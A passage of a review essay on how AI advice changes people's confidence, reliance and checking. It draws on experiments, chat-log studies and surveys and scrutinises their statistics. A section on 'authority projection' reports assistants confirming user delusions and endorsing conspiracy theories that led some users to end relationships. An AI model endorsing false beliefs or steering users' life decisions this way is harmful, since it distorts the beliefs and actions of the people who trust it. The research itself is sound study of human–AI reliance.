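Payments made people ask for advice less often in Studies 2 and 3, and improved accuracy with AI in all three studies that used them. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payments would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that AI weakened it. Payments made people with AI decline more often by about 6 percentage points in Studies 3 and 4, but not in Study 2, where the instructions mentioned the payments only once. The researchers did not record whether participants looked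 answers up elsewhere, so web searches could explain some of the improvement in accuracy.

Even with payments, people with AI declined far too few questions. They lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about a cent or less for people without AI. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Only Study 2 measured confidence. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Without payments, people working alone averaged 29.6 and people with AI averaged 75.9, about two and a half times as high. With payments, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5, nearly double. Without payments, the confidence of people working alone closely matched their accuracy on average, since they got 28% of answers right, while those with AI got 10% right.

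### Is this misplaced confidence in oneself?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was usually wrong, the fall in refusals can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants had no obvious way to know that the AI was unreliable on these questions. Someone who believes an assistant is right 75% of the time should give its answer and report 75% confidence, which is very close to what participants did. Under the payment rule, answering has a higher expected payment than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants' mistake was to overestimate the AI's accuracy on these questions, and the choice of questions made that mistake as costly as possible.

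People were also rating the answer, whether it came from them or the assistant. "I don't know" is a natural reply for someone relying only on memory. Once an assistant names a car, a person who still doesn't remember it has to judge whether the assistant is right. The experiments show that people judged this badly, but not that they came to think they knew more about films.

Capraro told IBM Think that participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only partway towards human advice. The comparison is loose because participants were choosing between distinct answers, such as Fiat or Toyota, and could not move partway. They also had little confidence in their own answers. The study had no group that got the same wrong answers from a human film buff, so it can't show whether AI made the difference.

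An experiment with a more accurate assistant supports the more charitable reading. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 reasoning and information problems. All the students answered each problem alone before giving a final answer. In between, a third of them had no further step, a third discussed the problem with ChatGPT, and a third discussed it with ChatGPT and answered three reflection questions. For these questions, students gave their own reason for the answer, identified which part of ChatGPT's explanation had evidence behind it, and said what would make them reject its recommendation. ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time, and students learned after each problem whether they had been right.

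| Group | Final confidence | Final accuracy | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.4 | 65.8% | – |
| ChatGPT | 76.1 | 72.4% | 62.4% |
| ChatGPT with reflection | 72.3 | 75.1% | 39.7% |

ChatGPT raised students' confidence by about 8 points and their accuracy by about 7, so their confidence matched their accuracy almost as well as it did without help. The large mismatch in the film experiments therefore seems to come mainly from the AI's errors, though the feedback may also have helped Ren's students keep their confidence matched to their accuracy.

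### Do people know how much they relied on the AI?

Ren also asked students after each problem how much the AI had influenced them, and concluded that those without the reflection questions tended to underestimate their reliance. The published figures can't support this. Ren standardised reported influence and actual follow rate so that each averaged zero across the two ChatGPT groups, then subtracted one from the other. Since the groups were the same size, their average differences must add up to zero, but the paper reports −0.22 for one group and −0.02 for the other.

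Even correct figures of this kind could only show that one group underestimated more than the other, because standardising removes any error that everyone shares.

The 59% follow rate that Ren gives for students who used ChatGPT without reflection also looks wrong. To reach 72.4% accuracy while accepting 62.4% of the wrong advice, these students must have followed at least 90% of the right advice, so their overall follow rate must have been at least 81%.

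The effect of the reflection questions on wrong advice doesn't depend on those figures, and Ren assigned the questions at random. Wrong advice appeared on a third of the problems, so rejecting 23 percentage points more of it could have raised accuracy by up to 7.5 points, but accuracy rose by only 2.7. Students may have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers, or rejected some right advice. Their confidence fell along with their acceptance of wrong advice, but the questions also made them spend longer on each problem, so lower confidence may not be why they rejected more of the wrong advice.

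### Choosing advice and receiving it by chance

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked about confidence before and after the advice. In their first study, 200 Americans planned four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. For each event, they first rated their confidence in planning it and in an AI's information about it. They could then ask for a ready-made plan from GPT-4, and did so for 81% of events.

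People who had been more confident in themselves asked the AI less often. The odds of asking were about a fifth as high for each standard deviation of extra self-confidence, and about five times as high for each standard deviation of extra confidence in the AI. Among people who had asked, those who had been more confident in themselves also copied slightly less of the AI's plan. The similarity between their text and the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 per standard deviation. Earlier self-confidence was thus much more strongly related to whether people asked than to how they used the reply.

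These ratings came before the advice on that event, so that advice can't have caused them. They still don't prove that self-confidence affected whether hosts asked for advice, since an experienced host may be confident but not ask because they already have a plan.

In the first study, people who had declined the advice were more confident in themselves after planning than those who had taken it, even after adjustment for their earlier ratings. In the second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly gave 146 of 300 people the AI's plan for the middle two events, and the two groups showed no average difference in later self-confidence (p = 0.999). The gap in the first study therefore probably came from choosing to decline rather than from the advice lowering self-confidence. People who declined may have wanted to justify that choice or found they could manage alone.

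According to the paper's summary, exposure to advice increases people's confidence in themselves. The evidence is an interaction (p = 0.042), meaning that the effect of advice depended on how confident people were at the start. People who started one standard deviation below average in confidence ended about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without it, while those who started one standard deviation above average ended about 0.11 lower. So advice may have reassured people who doubted themselves, but it also seems to have made confident people slightly less sure, and the two effects cancelled out on average.

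Any effect on self-confidence also seems to have been short-lived. Everyone planned the last event without AI, and people who had seen advice on the middle two were no more confident about it than people who hadn't. Two pieces of advice on different kinds of event may be too few to change how people see themselves in general.

The advice had a clearer effect on people's confidence in the AI, which rose on the events where they received it. Their plans for those events were also more complete, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer compared with 44% without advice. But the researchers had secretly removed some important steps from the AI's plans, such as reserving a campsite. People included 18% of these steps with advice and 25% without it. People who had been more confident in themselves included more of the missing steps whether or not they had advice, perhaps because they were better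 at planning.

### Taking on the AI's certainty

People infer how confident an AI is from its tone and speed, and they may then adopt that level of confidence themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, looked for this effect among 270 Americans who predicted whether people described in short profiles earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then another 40 alone, and reported their confidence in each. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80%.

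Participants' average confidence was about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's in the second stage than in the first. Some of this shift remained after the AI was removed. The shift was smaller among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and by the last stage their confidence no longer differed clearly from its starting level.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* presents this as evidence that a confident AI raises people's confidence in themselves. Li and colleagues randomised the feedback and the AI's role, but every participant saw the same AI. There was no comparison group with a less confident AI or no AI, so growing familiarity with the task could explain some of the shift. Accuracy did not change between stages, but people can feel surer of a routine without getting better at it. The experiment gives better evidence that feedback weakens the shift,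 but this doesn't show what causes it.

If people do become as confident as the AI advising them, they may follow its advice too rarely. Participants in Li and colleagues' study were right only 64% of the time on their own, but one who had come to feel 80% sure of their answer would see no reason to switch to the answer of an AI that was right 80% of the time.

### Does AI help separate self-assessment from skill?

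*Beyond the Steeper Curve* proposes that using AI can raise people's opinion of their own ability more than it raises their understanding. When people work without tools, the quality of their work is a fair guide to what they understand. With AI, a beginner can produce an expert-looking report, and the paper argues that people then judge their ability by the report. It calls this "metacognitive decoupling" and presents it as a working model with predictions that researchers still have to test.

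The paper relies most on two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved logical-reasoning problems from the LSAT. In the first, people using ChatGPT scored about 3 points higher than a reference group but overestimated their own score by about 4 points. Low scorers usually overestimate themselves most (the Dunning–Kruger effect), but this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used ChatGPT. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a research institute's summary of the work, adds that people who considered themselves more AI literate overestimated more, and that most users sent only one prompt per question.

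These data concern people's estimates of a score they achieved with ChatGPT's help. A participant who copied ChatGPT's answers and thought it was almost always right would overestimate the score without overestimating their own logical ability. Copying could also explain the weaker Dunning–Kruger pattern, because scores that come largely from the AI are a weaker measure of the user's skill.

There is also evidence that AI can improve people's work without improving their skills. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practised with tutors based on GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse than the control group on a later test without AI. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided that loss. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) review the evidence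 and conclude that handing thinking over to AI can impede learning and let skills decay, depending on how people use it.

The proposal also requires that people fail to notice the difference. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people's predicted scores on a final test with their actual scores. All five groups underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group that had not used AI and by 0.53 to 0.68 in the four that had. The paper found no clear difference between the groups (p = 0.22). People who had used AI were also not clearly worse at telling which of their answers were right.

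This counts against a large illusion of skill, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Combining the four AI groups using the published averages gives a gap of about a third of a question between them and the control group. A gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, but that comparison was unplanned, so it is weak evidence. The gap could come from AI users predicting higher scores or earning lower ones, and the proposal allows for either.

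### A possible loop

AI advice could start a cycle in which it raises people's confidence, higher confidence makes them check less, and unchecked answers give them no reason to doubt themselves or the AI. Randomized experiments support the first step, at least for confidence in specific answers. Marcoccia and colleagues, Ren, and Shaw and Nave all found that people became surer of their answers with AI. The evidence that this confidence grows into a higher opinion of one's own ability is much weaker, and in Colombatto and colleagues' study the advice had no detectable effect on the next unaided task.

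If advice makes people more confident in themselves, they should ask for less of it and follow less of it, which would slow the cycle down. More confidence in the AI should have the opposite effect. Colombatto and colleagues' results fit the second possibility better, since seeing advice raised people's confidence in the AI, and people with more of that confidence asked for advice more often. But the link between confidence in the AI and asking is a correlation, and the rise in that confidence did not clearly carry over to the last event.

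None of these experiments tested whether higher confidence makes people check less. Colombatto and colleagues' participants missed more of the removed steps when they had advice, but that effect was no stronger among people with more confidence in themselves or in the AI. They may have missed the steps because they started from the AI's list instead of making their own.

Researchers could test this step by randomly assigning people to groups and changing how the groups rate their own ability, as suggested earlier. They would record how often each group followed the advice, opened a source and caught an error.

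## What real conversations and surveys show

In an experiment, researchers decide what the assistant says and know whether it is right. Researchers who study records of real conversations usually have neither advantage, but they see people asking about their own deadlines, code and relationships, with something to gain or lose. Surveys can cover what the records leave out, such as how much users trust an assistant and what they do after closing the chat, but they depend on people reporting it accurately.

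A chat record shows what the user typed next, but it often doesn't show whether they relied on the advice. If an assistant says that applications close on Friday and the user replies, "Thanks, now help me with the cover letter," the user may believe the date, may have checked it elsewhere, or may not care about it. If the user closes the chat instead, there is no reply to study. Records are also a poor guide to cause and effect. If users question hedged answers more often, the hedges may have made them doubtful, or the questions may have been hard enough that the assistant hedged and the users already had doubts.

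### How often users question an answer

Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, drawn from two datasets. ShareChat contains publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to have them collected. The newest conversations date from October 2025.

A language model picked out the 368,644 pairs in which the user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. It labelled a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), as challenging if the user disputed the answer or proposed a different one, and as accepting if the user carried on. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers, and Biswas and Lin call both kinds of reply "scrutiny".

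The true share of answers that users scrutinised is probably a little higher than the labels indicate. A human coder reviewed 200 replies with each label and agreed with about 90% of the checking and challenging labels, but only 81% of the accepting ones. If the coder was right, users scrutinised between 30% and 40% of the answers, depending on what the mislabelled acceptances were. Nobody established whether the answers were correct, so frequent scrutiny could mean that users caught many errors or that they argued with good advice.

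Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users showed scrutiny in at least about 71% of those exchanges. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more likely to be in this group (14.0%) than those that began with a request for help with writing (5.2%).

### Answers that mention evidence and answers that link to it

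Of the answers that users responded to, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report, but only 1.33% gave a web address. Taken at face value, these figures mean that assistants appealed to authority 24 times as often as they gave a web address.

The real gap is probably smaller. Biswas and Lin found the appeals to authority by matching phrases, and when a person reviewed about 20 of the matches, only two-thirds were genuine, which would reduce the share to about 21%, not counting any appeals that the phrases missed. The records also seem to have lost many links. Perplexity, a search assistant, normally displays its sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a web address, so many users must have seen sources that are missing from the records.

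### Small differences in scrutiny

To compare answers with and without a feature, Biswas and Lin used relative risk ratios. For checking and uncertain wording, the calculation is

relative risk ratio = (checks per acceptance after uncertain answers) / (checks per acceptance after other answers)

When an answer contained uncertain wording, the odds that users checked it rather than accepted it were 1.10 times as high, and the odds that they challenged it rather than accepted it were 1.04 times as high, after adjusting for the conversation's opening topic, the length of the answer, the model and a few other things. If users accept 71 of every 100 answers without uncertain wording, check 12 and challenge 17, then with uncertain wording they would accept about 69.7, check 13.0 and challenge 17.3, which is about one extra check per 100 answers.

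The table gives the ratios for several features. The figures for web addresses come from a cruder analysis that accounted for the platform but not the exact model.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (could be chance) | 1.08 |
| Appeal to an outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Statement of the answer's limits | 1.47 | 1.67 |
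| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |

Uncertain wording was the only feature clearly more associated with checking than with challenging, and the difference was slight. The difference was larger in conversations about technical problems, where the ratio was 1.08 for checking and 0.86 for challenging. Perhaps when an assistant says that a setting might be the cause, users have little to dispute but want to know how to find out whether it is.

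Overall, the wording of an answer only weakly predicts how the user will respond. Biswas and Lin tested how well a statistical model could distinguish the three kinds of reply in conversations it was not trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.55 using only features of the answer, 0.59 using only the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation, and 0.62 using everything.

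### Does authority language lower people's guard?

In the records, users questioned answers more often when the answers appealed to research or experts, or included web addresses. The difference is small for appeals to authority, where users in the example above would question 31.3 answers out of 100 instead of 29. In the citation experiments, by contrast, people trusted answers more when they had links, whether or not the links were any good.

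The subject of the conversation could explain a difference of that size. Assistants probably appeal to research more often when a claim is disputed or important, and users have more reason to question such claims. The analysis accounted for only seven broad topics, so a question about a film's release date and one about a drug's side effects could both count as "Seeking Information".

Another possibility is that users' doubts lead the assistant to use authority language. A user who doubts an answer asks for a source, the assistant invokes one, and the user, still doubtful, questions that too. Biswas and Lin accounted for how far into the conversation an answer came, but not for whether the user had questioned the previous answer. Judging by their published figures, users questioned about 22% of answers that came straight after one they had accepted, and about half of those that came after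 one they had questioned. With a gap that large, the whole difference would appear if authority language followed a questioned answer only about 8 percentage points more often than other language does. Most of this repetition comes from users being more sceptical throughout some conversations, but sceptical users may also ask for sources from the start.

Authority language could make people less likely to question an answer and still be associated with more scrutiny in these records, because the analysis leaves out answers that got no reply. Suppose 100 users get a plain answer. Forty are satisfied and don't reply, 42 accept it and continue the conversation, and 18 question it, so the recorded rate of scrutiny is 18 out of 60, or 30%. Another 100 users get an answer that appeals to an official notice. Fifty are satisfied and don't reply, 34 accept it and continue, and 16 question it. The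 recorded rate is now 16 out of 50, or 32%, although fewer users questioned the answer.

It is also possible that authority language does prompt questions, because it gives users something to ask for, such as the official notice. If so, it should be more strongly associated with checking than with challenging. The ratios are consistent with this, at 1.18 for checking and 1.07 for challenging, but the difference could be due to chance.

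If this last explanation is right, a user can ask for the notice while trusting the assistant. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the experiments it reviews never directly tested whether trust makes people verify less in everyday chatbot use. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted a chatbot highly either didn't check its answers or asked the same chatbot to check them. Asking an assistant to confirm its own answer is a weak check, but Biswas and Lin would count the participants who did this as scrutinising.

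The records therefore don't contradict the citation experiments, and they can't show whether authority language makes people more or less careful. The evidence that confident wording makes people less careful is slightly better. Biswas and Lin analysed 11 ChatGPT model versions in WildChat separately. Confident wording was associated with less scrutiny in six versions and more in none, while authority language was associated with more scrutiny in four and less in none. This analysis was exploratory, and it conflicts with the pooled result in the table, where users challenged confident answers slightly more often.

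### Less questioning when the assistant makes something

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, looked for signs of skilled use in 9,830 conversations for its *AI Fluency Index* (2026). All took place on Claude.ai during one week in January 2026 and included several exchanges. A language model recorded whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact or stating a goal. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for output such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

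| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Kept refining the work | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

With this many conversations, even the smallest of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance. Across the whole sample, users who kept refining the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. But when Claude made something, users kept refining more often and still questioned its reasoning less, so hurry doesn't explain the drop in questioning.

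Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished, which would mean that polish makes people less critical. But Anthropic compared conversations that produced an artifact with those that didn't, rather than polished work with rough work.

Anthropic also offers two less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in these tasks, since a page layout, for example, has few to check. Users may also test the product outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Running a script and getting an error message is a better check than asking Claude to explain its reasoning, but only the request for an explanation is counted as questioning.

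Biswas and Lin's findings give some support to the second explanation. In their data, conversations that began with a request for technical help were especially likely to contain a lot of scrutiny, and a user who reports that the code doesn't work counts as challenging. That user has tested the code, but hasn't checked a fact or asked for a rationale in Anthropic's sense. Testing explains the drop for documents less easily, because users can't check whether a report is true by running it. Separate results for code and documents would help show how much of the drop comes from testing.

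The rise in instructions might explain why users pointed out missing context less often, since someone who has given the goal, the format and an example has left less out.

### Users who treat the assistant as an authority

In most of the experiments, the authority came from a label the researchers had chosen, but users can also give an assistant authority themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They use the term "authority projection" for treating the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance, and they rate its severity. Saying "you're the expert on this" counts as mild, regularly saying "you know better than me" as moderate, and submitting to the AI completely as severe.

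It was rare. According to Anthropic's summary, the mild form appeared in about 1 in 175 conversations, the moderate form in 1 in 8,500 and the severe form in 1 in 3,900. That makes roughly 8,600 mild, 180 moderate and 380 severe cases in the whole sample.

The severe form was twice as common as the moderate one, which is odd. The scale may capture two different things, ordinary deference at the mild end and elaborate relationships or role play at the severe end. In one group of severe cases, for example, users addressed the AI as "Master" and called themselves its servant. Among the moderate and severe cases, users most often treated the AI as an expert or mentor. In the next most common pattern, users made the AI call *them* master, which is the reverse of authority projection, and the classifier had included these cases by mistake.

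Sharma and colleagues also rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an AI that confirms a user's delusion could distort beliefs, and one that writes all of a user's messages in a relationship could distort actions. The more users treated the AI as an authority, the more common such conversations were, and the larger the share of them that showed signs of actual distortion. Some users appeared to end relationships because of conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages it had drafted. Overall, signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%.

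Part of this association comes from the definitions, because a user who keeps asking "what should I do?" can raise the ratings for both authority and handing over decisions. The same language model also gave both ratings after reading the same conversation. Longer conversations give users more chances to show either pattern. People in a crisis may both look for an authority and make choices they regret, whatever the assistant says.

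Mild deference is more relevant to everyday reliance, but the study is least informative about it. It may be more common than 1 in 175, because an initial filter removed purely technical conversations, where a user might well tell Claude that it is the expert. It may also be harmless; Sharma and colleagues compare it to treating a doctor as an authority, which is usually appropriate.

User ratings would not reliably reveal these problems. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

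### What workers and students report

None of these records include how confident users were in themselves. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked about this in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) who used AI at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks for which they had used AI. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in their own ability to do it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the result. They reported thinking critically for 59% of the tasks.

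Workers reported critical thinking less often when they were more confident in the AI and more often when they were more confident in themselves. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. At that rate, a worker who reported it on 60% of tasks when their confidence in the AI was 3 would report it on about 27% when it was 5. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in one's own ability, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the result. These links with self-confidence are much weaker, and both only just met the usual standard for statistical significance.

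This agrees with the experiments in which people who were surer of their own answers followed advice less. But more critical thinking doesn't always mean less reliance. A worker can examine a draft carefully and then use every word, or reject it after a glance. Lee and colleagues similarly note that using output unedited may follow from a considered decision.

Thinking less can also be sensible. One participant didn't think critically about making a passage sound professional because it was a simple task that ChatGPT could do. People may be confident in the AI mainly on easy tasks, where there is less to think about. Other participants gave reasons that had little to do with confidence, such as a sales quota that left no time to consider the results. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causes.

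General trust in AI was not linked to critical thinking once the analysis included confidence in the AI for the specific task. Shaw and Nave did link general trust to following the assistant, but they did not ask about confidence in the AI on each puzzle, so their measure of general trust may have reflected that confidence.

The best survey evidence here on perceived authority comes from *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), which surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. The students rated their overall trust in ChatGPT and seven of its qualities. Perceived expertise had the strongest correlation with trust (0.55). With the other six qualities held constant, each extra point for expertise was associated with 0.34 more points of trust on a five-point scale. ChatGPT's reputation and human-likeness had no clear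 link with trust in that analysis.

This fits the idea that a label matters only if it changes how competent people think an adviser is. But believing that ChatGPT is an expert is so close to trusting it that a strong correlation would be expected. Bouyzourn and Birch did not vary any authority cue, and they measured trust, not whether students followed ChatGPT's answers.

In the same study, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than other students (3.43 against 2.85 out of 5). Good experiences may have built trust, or students who trusted it may have used it more. Those who said they understood how language models work trusted it slightly less than the rest (3.06 against 3.35). Because the students reported their own understanding, the difference could reflect knowledge of the technology or just a sceptical attitude.

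### The limits of self-report

Surveys depend on people noticing what they do, remembering it and being willing to report it. People often fail to notice, as when the Olympics forecasters misjudged whose advice had influenced them. Lee and colleagues found that some workers confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into critical thinking, particularly when they were happy with the AI's output. Their survey also began by explaining critical thinking with examples, which may have led people to see more of it in their own work.

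In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents said they had received inaccurate information from an AI chatbot in the previous 30 days. People can report only the errors they caught, so those who check less may report fewer. The survey therefore can't measure how often the chatbots were wrong, or how often users believed them when they were.

People may also say they check AI answers more often than they do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. In the experiments that offered links, participants usually ignored them. Those participants may have had less reason to check than people using AI for work or study, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated.

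Even when people honestly report that they check only some AI answers, we don't know which ones. One participant verified answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear. This saves time and catches obvious mistakes, but it would miss a wrong answer that was clear and plausible.
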